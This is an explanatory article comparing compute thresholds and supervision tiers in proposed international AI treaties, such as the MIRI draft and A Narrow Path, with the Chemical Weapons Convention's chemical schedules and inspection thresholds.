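# Tiered limits on training compute and AI chips in proposed international treaties

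## Training compute, AI chips and the idea of a tiered treaty

Several proposed international treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would limit the computation used to build AI models. They sort training runs, and the chip clusters that carry them out, into tiers by size. They would ban the largest, require approval or at least a report for those in the middle, and leave the smallest unrestricted. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly sorts chemicals into graded lists, though the best-documented AI drafts take many of their mechanisms from nuclear treaties. Researchers and campaign groups wrote these drafts, and no state has adopted one.

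### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training run sets these weights. A computer works through a large body of data, compares the model's output with a target (such as the next word of a text), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, the first run on large general datasets, and post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and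 reward) that adapt the model to its uses.

Drafters measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for fractions and very large numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or group of chips performs these operations, so multiplying it by the running time in seconds gives the total FLOP.

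The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds, and a thousand of them would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ in a hundred days. Real runs fall short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other; at half speed the total would be about 4.3 × 10²⁴. A hundred chips would need a thousand days to reach the same total. A cap on total operations therefore does not limit how fast a run may go, and a developer with few chips could in principle exceed it undetected by running them for long enough. For this reason the MIRI draft also caps the speed of the hardware that anyone may operate without supervision, which, as Scher and colleagues explain, would make an illegally large run on such hardware infeasibly slow.

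An AI chip is a processor that performs many of these operations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers developed for drawing images and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010. A cluster is a set of chips that work as a single system, normally in one building and connected by very fast links. The drafts and statistics often give a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents. A cluster with 32 H100-equivalents is as fast as 32 H100s, whatever chips it contains. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

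Once a model is trained, its weights can stay fixed. Running it, for example to answer a question or label a picture, is called inference. A single inference uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training one takes tens of thousands. Yet users make so many requests that inference takes most of the world's AI compute; company estimates cited in the paper, now several years old, put the share as high as 90 per cent. A limit on training therefore leaves most everyday use of AI unrestricted. It also does little about a dangerous model that already exists, since anyone who obtains the weights can run them on comparatively little equipment.

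### Why drafters chose compute

Regulators can estimate the compute of a training run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, which accounts for much of the interest in controlling compute. They can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may have copied it. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before dangerous systems exist, because otherwise the controls must also cover inference, which would require far more intrusive monitoring.

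Training compute is worth measuring only if it affects what a model can do. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. A model's error on its training task falls along a power law as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the error that training can remove by roughly the same proportion. Scaling laws predict particular skills less reliably, and Sastry and colleagues note that these can appear suddenly. Whether compute is a fair measure of danger is much disputed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes a more modest claim, drawn from earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, that a compute threshold can serve as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

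Drafters could instead base the treaty on capabilities and ban models that can do certain dangerous things, but capabilities are hard to test reliably. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI safety institute has declined to treat its own evaluations as certificates of safety. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes expected capabilities among the triggers in its proposal, but concedes that they are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

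Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, argue that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of an AI model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for free once they are public. The United States government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is difficult to quantify, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them, their owner can shut a user out, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Large clusters are also conspicuous. In the paper's example, a 20,000-chip machine would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. But the paper acknowledges that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that a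 satellite image of a data centre does not reveal whether the machines inside are training a model, running one, or doing ordinary office computing.

AI chips are also easier to control because few companies make them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Design is less concentrated than the other two stages, and Epoch AI also tracks AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A treaty body that oversaw these five companies would cover most of the hardware, though the remaining 29 per cent still amounts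 to millions of chips.

Advocates often compare chips with uranium, and Sastry and colleagues examine the comparison in detail. Turning uranium ore into fuel or weapons material is slow, costly and open to monitoring at several points, and so is making chips and training a model on them. Chipmaking may depend on even fewer suppliers, since some steps have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has at least six. But chips emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. Sastry and colleagues' more serious reservation is that anyone who downloads a published set of weights has a finished model and can skip the training that the controls were meant to catch, whereas weapon designs alone have seldom been enough to give a country the bomb.

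Governments have already acted on this reasoning without a treaty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold to identify general-purpose models whose providers have extra duties.

### Why the limits come in tiers

The chips that could train a forbidden model also run translation services, analyse medical scans and steer experimental cars, and nothing about the hardware distinguishes these uses. This is the dual-use problem, familiar from chemicals and nuclear fuel. Scher and colleagues recognise that after a flat ban on AI chips, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to intervene. They reject a ban because it would sacrifice safe and useful applications. It would also affect many users beyond the leading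 AI companies, since a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Drafters therefore keep the chips legal and set duties that depend on the quantity.

Suppose a treaty draws a lower line at 1,000 units of training compute and an upper line at 50,000. A university group that needs 200 units for a model to read X-rays is in the free tier and need not notify anyone. A company that plans to train a translation model with 20,000 units is in the supervised tier and must first make a declaration, obtain a licence or admit monitors, depending on the draft. A laboratory that wants to use 900,000 units is in the prohibited tier and may not begin. The tiers ignore what each model is for, which makes the rule simple but blunt. Some drafts allow exceptions. Under the MIRI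 draft, for example, the treaty's technical body could authorise some specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical purposes.

Clusters can be tiered the same way, by speed instead of total operations. The free tier is a safeguard as well as a convenience. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute can threaten personal privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and the first safeguard they list is to exclude small-scale computing entirely.

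### The main drafts

The proposals differ a good deal in form, and not all have three tiers. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that some set a single threshold, others add a higher one above which only an international laboratory may build models, and some add an outright ban at the highest level.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a United Nations treaty with its own organisation for monitoring and enforcement. Under *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify whole countries, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation sets up a commission and a joint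 safety laboratory. PauseAI's proposal (2024) centres on an international AI safety agency. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, defines its tiers by judgments of tolerable and unacceptable risk instead of FLOP. Compute limits are also one part of two longer policy plans, *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre.

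Scholefield and colleagues conclude their review by recommending a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block oversized training runs by controlling chips, clusters and supply chains. The MIRI draft, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, followed in November 2025. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its fifteen articles, with commentary and precedents, are written for a coalition led jointly by the United States and China.

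### Political status

No treaty of this kind is in force. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on compute. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Some scholars doubt that any AI treaty is feasible soon, because the major powers are rivals and ratification is slow. They would put the effort into voluntary standards and existing institutions instead.

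MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes that the United States and China proceed in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would track its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after taking these steps.

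A small part of this happened in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Huizhong Wu, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the summit "produced no major breakthroughs". The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating a ban like MIRI's. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* carried the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed on the term. According to the official descriptions in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". On 11 November the Russian state outlet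 Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. As of early December 2026, neither government had announced negotiations on limits for training runs or chips.

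## How the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention work

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs it on behalf of 193 member states. By July 2023, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025), its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent from eight states. The schedules serve the OPCW's ongoing task of checking that ordinary chemical plants are not making new weapons.

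### A ban wider than the lists

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form one), counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, so the ban also covers toxic chemicals that have not yet been invented.

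OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the condition about quantity the principle of consistency. It lets inspectors check amounts as well as stated intentions. A defence laboratory can plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but if it held several hundred kilograms, the amount alone would be evidence against it.

The ban also covers chemicals that are not in the convention's schedules. Chlorine is in none of them because industry uses it widely, but filling a bomb with it breaks the treaty, as filling one with sarin does. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes chlorine's recent use as a weapon. The Annex on Chemicals, which contains the three schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify the chemicals that states must report and inspectors may look for.

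### What puts a chemical in a schedule

The guidelines in the Annex weigh a chemical's toxicity and its closeness to a finished weapon against the extent of its legitimate use. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes. A chemical may qualify because it has a history as a weapon, is toxic enough to serve as one, closely resembles a chemical already on the list, or is a precursor one production step away from a listed agent. Examples include the nerve agent sarin, mustard gas, and the plant toxin ricin.

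Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or could be used as weapons or to make them, but that industry may produce on a large scale. Phosgene, for example, was a choking agent in the First World War and is now used to make common plastics.

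The Convention's guidelines describe a Schedule 1 chemical as a "high risk" to the treaty, with properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon. For Schedule 2 the terms are "significant risk" and "could", and for Schedule 3 they are "risk" and "might". The guidelines contain no numerical criteria, such as a lethal dose, for placing a chemical in a schedule. They list factors that states must take into account in making a collective judgment. Once a chemical is scheduled, quantity thresholds determine how much of it a state or a plant may have before particular duties apply.

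### The duties in each tier

Schedule 1 comes closest to a prohibition. Under Part VI of the Convention's Verification Annex, a state may produce, hold or use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It must do most of its production at a single small facility, where production lines may not run continuously, no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the vessels above 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total. A state may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine.

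A state must describe a new facility of this kind to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. The state then reports each year what the facility did and what it plans to do next. Inspectors visit the facility and may leave monitoring instruments there. Even in this category, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine is exempt from declaration.

The rules depend more on quantity thresholds in the lower tiers. The figures in the table are annual quantities. The notice period for Schedule 1 comes from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

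| Class | Declaration required | Inspection possible | Notice before arrival | Longest visit | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production facilities except the smallest laboratories | Every declared facility | 24 hours | Depends on risk | Banned |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours | Banned |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours | Banned |
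| Schedule 2: precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | Banned |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | No rule for this class |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | No rule for this class |

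For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold, so the OPCW learns about many plants that it has no right to inspect routinely. These thresholds apply to plants that make, process or consume a chemical, while the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production. A factory that buys 500 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride a year does not have to declare it under Schedule 3, but one that makes 31 tonnes does. Schedule 3 producers also report their output less precisely, in broad ranges such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

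The last two rows of the table cover plants that may never have handled a listed chemical. They are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities", according to UK government guidance (2016). Equipment that makes pesticides might later be used to make chemical weapons. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which occur in many of the classic chemical weapons agents. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

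Inspectors choose Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites at random, with weightings for geography and for what is known about each site. To protect countries with large industries, the convention limits yearly inspections in these two classes to three plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites in them, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 400 can receive at most 20.

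Of the 200 industry inspections the OPCW reported for 2024, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at plants making unlisted chemicals. The plants making unlisted chemicals received more than two-thirds of the inspections, but they are also by far the most numerous. Schedule 1 facilities, which handle the riskiest chemicals, were inspected most closely, with an average of about 21 inspector-days per inspection, compared with about 8 for a plant making unlisted chemicals.

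Trade rules give countries a reason to join. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. The recipient may not pass them on. Since 2000, members have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. For Schedule 3 exports to non-members, the importing government must certify who will use the chemical and for what, and promise that nobody will re-export it.

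The system relies on governments to report honestly. By the end of May 2025, 83 states had declared activities for 2024, and 69 of them had sent at least part of their declaration on time (OPCW, 2025). Concealment is a more serious problem than lateness. OPCW staff spent a decade trying to resolve gaps in Syria's declarations and had not finished when the government there fell in December 2024. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any location in that member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may learn the exact location only 12 hours before the team reaches its border. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

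### One plant in the system

Suppose a chemical company opens a new production line in January 2027 and plans to make 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for an ink manufacturer. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor, and 15 tonnes is above both thresholds. The company reports its plans to the national authority that every member state must have, and the government passes them to the OPCW by the start of November 2026. The declaration gives the plant's address, its production capacity, the expected quantity and the purpose. By the end of March 2028, the government must also report what the plant made in 2027.

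The first inspection should take place within a year of the first declaration. The Convention requires the OPCW to choose an unpredictable date and give the government 48 hours' notice. The team may stay for up to 96 hours. It compares production records with the declaration, checks that no thiodiglycol has gone missing, and takes samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Above all, it looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, most obviously mustard gas in this plant. Afterwards, the government and the OPCW normally reach an agreement on how future inspections will run. The site can receive no more than two inspections a year under these rules.

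In 2028 the ink manufacturer cuts its order, and the plant's output falls to 6 tonnes. The plant must still declare this output, and it remains open to inspection until the end of 2030 because the Schedule 2 thresholds also apply to the three previous calendar years.

The same site makes 150 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics and cement. That is enough to require a declaration but too little for a Schedule 3 inspection. The site also makes 2,000 tonnes of an unlisted organic dye, so it belongs on the list of other chemical production facilities, from which inspectors may pick it at random for a one-day visit. The company may sell the triethanolamine to a customer in a non-member country once that country's government has supplied an end-use certificate, but it may not sell the thiodiglycol to that customer at all.

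Now suppose the owner sets aside half a kilogram of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas for an attack. That thiodiglycol is a chemical weapon, even though the amount is far below every threshold and would not appear in any declaration.

### How states change the lists

The Convention's schedules are easier to change than its articles. To amend an article, a majority of all members must vote for the change at a special conference with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The schedules have a simpler procedure, which the treaty reserves for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. Any member may propose a change. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of the proposal. The recommendation becomes final if no state objects in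 the following 90 days. If one does, the full Conference of member states decides at its next session, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. An approved change binds all members 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, without ratification, so an uncontested change can take effect about a year after it is proposed.

Nobody changed the schedules for more than two decades. Their most conspicuous gap was the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting others to a new class of weapon. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. In June,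 two people in nearby Amesbury came across more of it in a discarded perfume bottle, and one died. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Whoever was responsible, the attack violated the treaty under the general-purpose criterion, although states had no duty to declare Novichoks as scheduled chemicals.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. The Executive Council recommended the proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, but Russia objected, which sent the matter to the Conference. Russia had meanwhile made its own five-part proposal, which the Council declined to recommend because members disagreed over whether the fifth group of chemicals met the criteria for Schedule 1. According to Costanzi and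 Koblentz, Russia suggested merging the two proposals, and the three sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, as OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reflects. The Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms.

The result was four new entries: two Novichok families, another Novichok agent, and a group of nerve agents called carbamates, which are unrelated to Novichoks. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes this as the first amendment of the Annex on Chemicals since the treaty came into force. The amendment took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

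The change also exposed some problems with lists. The Convention has no explicit rules on when facilities must report chemicals added to the list after they began work, so the OPCW's staff had to derive them from other provisions. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set a reporting deadline of 2 October 2020 for undeclared facilities that were already working with the new chemicals and meant to continue the following year. Facilities that no longer existed did not have to be reported. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia never had to declare the site under the new entries.

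Costanzi and Koblentz also warned that listing a single Novichok agent without its close relatives would leave room for variants. Later in 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning, apparently with a Novichok from outside the new entries, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*. That agent was illegal too, but its absence from the schedules meant weaker verification and export controls.

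### What an AI treaty could borrow

An AI treaty could borrow much of this system. It could require declarations at one level of compute and allow inspections only at a higher one, giving the treaty body a broad picture without the expense of inspecting every site. The declarations could cover next year's plans as well as last year's figures. A three-year look-back would suit data centres, whose owners can shift work from one site to another. Data centres that only serve users but could also train models are a natural counterpart to the class of unlisted chemicals. The limits on reaction vessels slow illegal production much as the MIRI draft's cap on unsupervised hardware would slow illegal training. Drafters could also put thresholds in an annex that states can change without ratification.

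The general-purpose criterion would be harder to transfer to AI. In an AI draft with a prohibited tier, the upper threshold is itself the ban, so a developer who stays just below it has not broken that rule, however dangerous the model. The chemical treaty has a ban that does not depend on its numerical thresholds. An AI treaty could copy this by banning the pursuit of some kind of system at any scale and using the tiers only to direct inspections. But the chemical rule is enforceable partly because quantity is evidence of purpose, since no peaceful use requires a tonne of sarin. A very large training run could have many peaceful purposes, and the developer may not know what the model will be able to do until it is finished.

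Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial value, so chemical companies gave up very little when governments restricted them. Schedule 3, which carries the lightest duties, contains chemicals that industry needs in thousands of tonnes. In the AI proposals, the strictest tier covers the largest training runs, which produce the most valuable products. States that accepted a ban on those runs would be giving up something they want, and the chemical precedent offers little evidence that they would agree to it.

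The schedules sort chemicals first by kind and then by amount, so one kilogram of BZ can trigger the same duty as a tonne of thiodiglycol. This is possible because a substance has a fixed identity. Sarin has the same molecular structure and registry number no matter who makes it or how. Chemists can also define a whole family of chemicals with a single formula. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) illustrates these formulas, the first of which covers sarin, the related agent soman and many variants that differ only in their side chains. Training compute has no such kinds, so a treaty that counts operations can sort only by amount.

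Because a listed chemical has a fixed identity, a laboratory can also test a residue for it. Inspectors at a data centre would have no residue to analyse. A chemical's properties do not change either, so sarin's place in Schedule 1 needs no revision, and states have to reopen the list only when someone invents or reveals a new agent. The capability that developers can get from a given amount of training compute rises as methods improve, so an AI threshold would need revision even without any secret developments.

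## The tiers in each draft treaty

Among the proposals that give numbers, the threshold for a ban on training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download, with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The MIRI draft would prohibit training a new model on that scale, while two of the other plans would not require a licence for it.

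### The thresholds side by side

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight deal only with verification and set no thresholds. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which is not on the list, sets no compute thresholds either. The list also leaves out an early treaty text with two thresholds, which *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) calls the Moratorium Threshold (the upper one) and the Danger Threshold (the lower one).

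Two entries on the list do not match the documents. Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions that figure only as an example of what regulatory proposals often contain, where it triggers "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban, and leaves the choice of threshold to a future governing body. Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the entry may reflect what the team had in mind. The list also shows no supervised band for post-training in the MIRI draft, but the draft counts post-training as a kind of training run, so a large fine-tuning job needs approval like any other run.

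All figures in the table below are in FLOP. Those for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who used the 2025 editions. The rest come from the drafts themselves.

| Draft | Prohibited tier | Supervised tier | Free tier | Condition for a supervised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty (Miotti) | Above 10²⁴ | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | Below 10²¹ | Compliance with national safety rules |
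| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Below 10²⁵ | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Below 10²⁵ | Licence |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No figure | No figure | No figure | Left to a future body |
| MIRI draft, new models | Above 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Below 10²² | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| MIRI draft, post-training | Above 10²³ | 10²² to 10²³ | Below 10²² | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors |

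The 2023 treaty and the MIRI draft count operations in different number formats, so their shared figure of 10²⁴ does not represent exactly the same amount of computation. Otherwise, they differ most in their lower thresholds. A machine with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, running at full speed would reach MIRI's lower threshold in about a week and the 2023 treaty's in less than 18 hours. The 2023 treaty would therefore regulate a good deal of work that a well-funded university laboratory can do over a weekend.

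The two licensing plans set the highest thresholds, leaving everything below 10²⁵ FLOP free. Their free tier includes all of MIRI's supervised tier and the part of its prohibited tier between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators who agreed in principle on three tiers would still have to settle almost all the terms, including the thresholds.

### What each draft is for

Much of the disagreement comes from the drafts' different aims. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no expiry date and a halt that could last for decades. They suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. A limit that may have to hold for decades needs room for error, so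 they set it slightly below the training compute of leading models from 2025. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

In a halt of this kind, the supervised tier also provides early warning. The treaty's technical body could test any model trained in that tier to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now yields. If the results were worrying, it could propose lower thresholds. Without a supervised tier, the coalition would have to learn about progress from intelligence reports and violations.

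Miotti's treaty would also impose a halt, despite the word "cap" in its title. States would negotiate an international agency, which could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would also research very powerful systems, so it would decide when to end a ban on systems it hoped to build itself. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. Its tiers could therefore bind only two countries at first, and those might not be the countries with the largest data centres.

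*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a temporary pause that governments could impose quickly, so most of the paper describes mechanisms for imposing one. One mechanism is offline licensing, in which a chip comes with a budget of operations and its owner needs a new licence once the budget is used up. An authority could renew licences automatically in normal times but refuse to renew them in a crisis. It could therefore prohibit a training run that it would have allowed a month earlier without changing any threshold in FLOP, which may be why the paper doesn't need a fixed one.

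The remaining two plans are closest to a licensing regime. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) divides AI development into what governments must prohibit and what they must manage. The prohibited part is mainly a runaway process that ends in superintelligence, which he wants defined as crisply as possible, with workable verification and enforcement. The managed part is powerful general systems, which already exist. He expects these to raise many grey areas and relies on strong institutions to deal with them. He treats prohibition as largely an international matter, since a developer can escape a local ban by moving. Individual countries, or groups of them, could handle much of the rest.

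*A Narrow Path* uses the same two training thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten report that both plans require an authority's approval before training, licences for developers or users, and a way to switch chips off. *A Narrow Path* would also require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute.

In a licensing regime, the middle tier has to be wide enough for commercial development, and a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP allows models trained with more compute than ones such as gpt-oss-120B. A halt has to constrain development immediately, so it bans models that companies have already shown they can build. MIRI's version is therefore much harder for companies and governments to accept, because they would be giving up something they already know how to do. Scher and colleagues accept the comparison with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the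 great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

### What the bans forbid

The 2023 treaty and the MIRI draft set the same upper limit but apply it to different acts. Miotti would have states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the limit, for both civilian and military purposes, with no exception for existing systems. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. If states had adopted the 2023 text unchanged at that point, companies would have had to withdraw those models, and anyone with a downloaded copy would have possessed a banned system.

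The MIRI draft bans only new training above its compute limit, and people may keep using models already trained above it. Scher and colleagues reason that the weights of many of these models are already public, so no one can stop their use, but that states can stop large modifications. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training for this purpose.

Because of the post-training limit, the same amount of compute can be legal or illegal depending on whether the developer trains a new model or an existing one. Training a new model from scratch with 2 × 10²³ FLOP falls in the supervised tier, but spending the same amount on improving gpt-oss-120B breaks the agreement, because any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training. The developer could apply for approval to improve gpt-oss-120B with 6 × 10²² FLOP, and would need no permission to do so with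 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Negotiators would have to clarify whether the post-training limit applies to entirely new models. The definition of post-training covers the later stages of training such models, but the commentary explains the limit as one for older models. If a developer pre-trained a new model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and then used 2 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be half of what the main threshold allows, but the second stage would be illegal under a literal reading.

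*A Narrow Path* sets no numerical limit on modifications. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it requires a developer to get a separate application licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities. This rule would cover a small but effective modification that falls below MIRI's limit. But it is harder to apply, because a developer often cannot tell how much a change will improve a model until after making it.

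Limits can also apply to running models. Aguirre describes hardware features that would let an authority license a set amount of inference at a time or cap how fast a model runs. The MIRI draft sets no such limit on existing models. Inspectors would monitor large clusters mainly to check that their owners are not using them for training.

### What supervision involves

Under the MIRI draft, the supervised tier is close to a ban with exceptions. The developer's government must report a run before it starts. Inspectors from the United States and China must be on site, and both must approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. To train a model at a hundredth of the prohibited scale, an American company would need China's consent, and a French company would need consent from both the United States and China.

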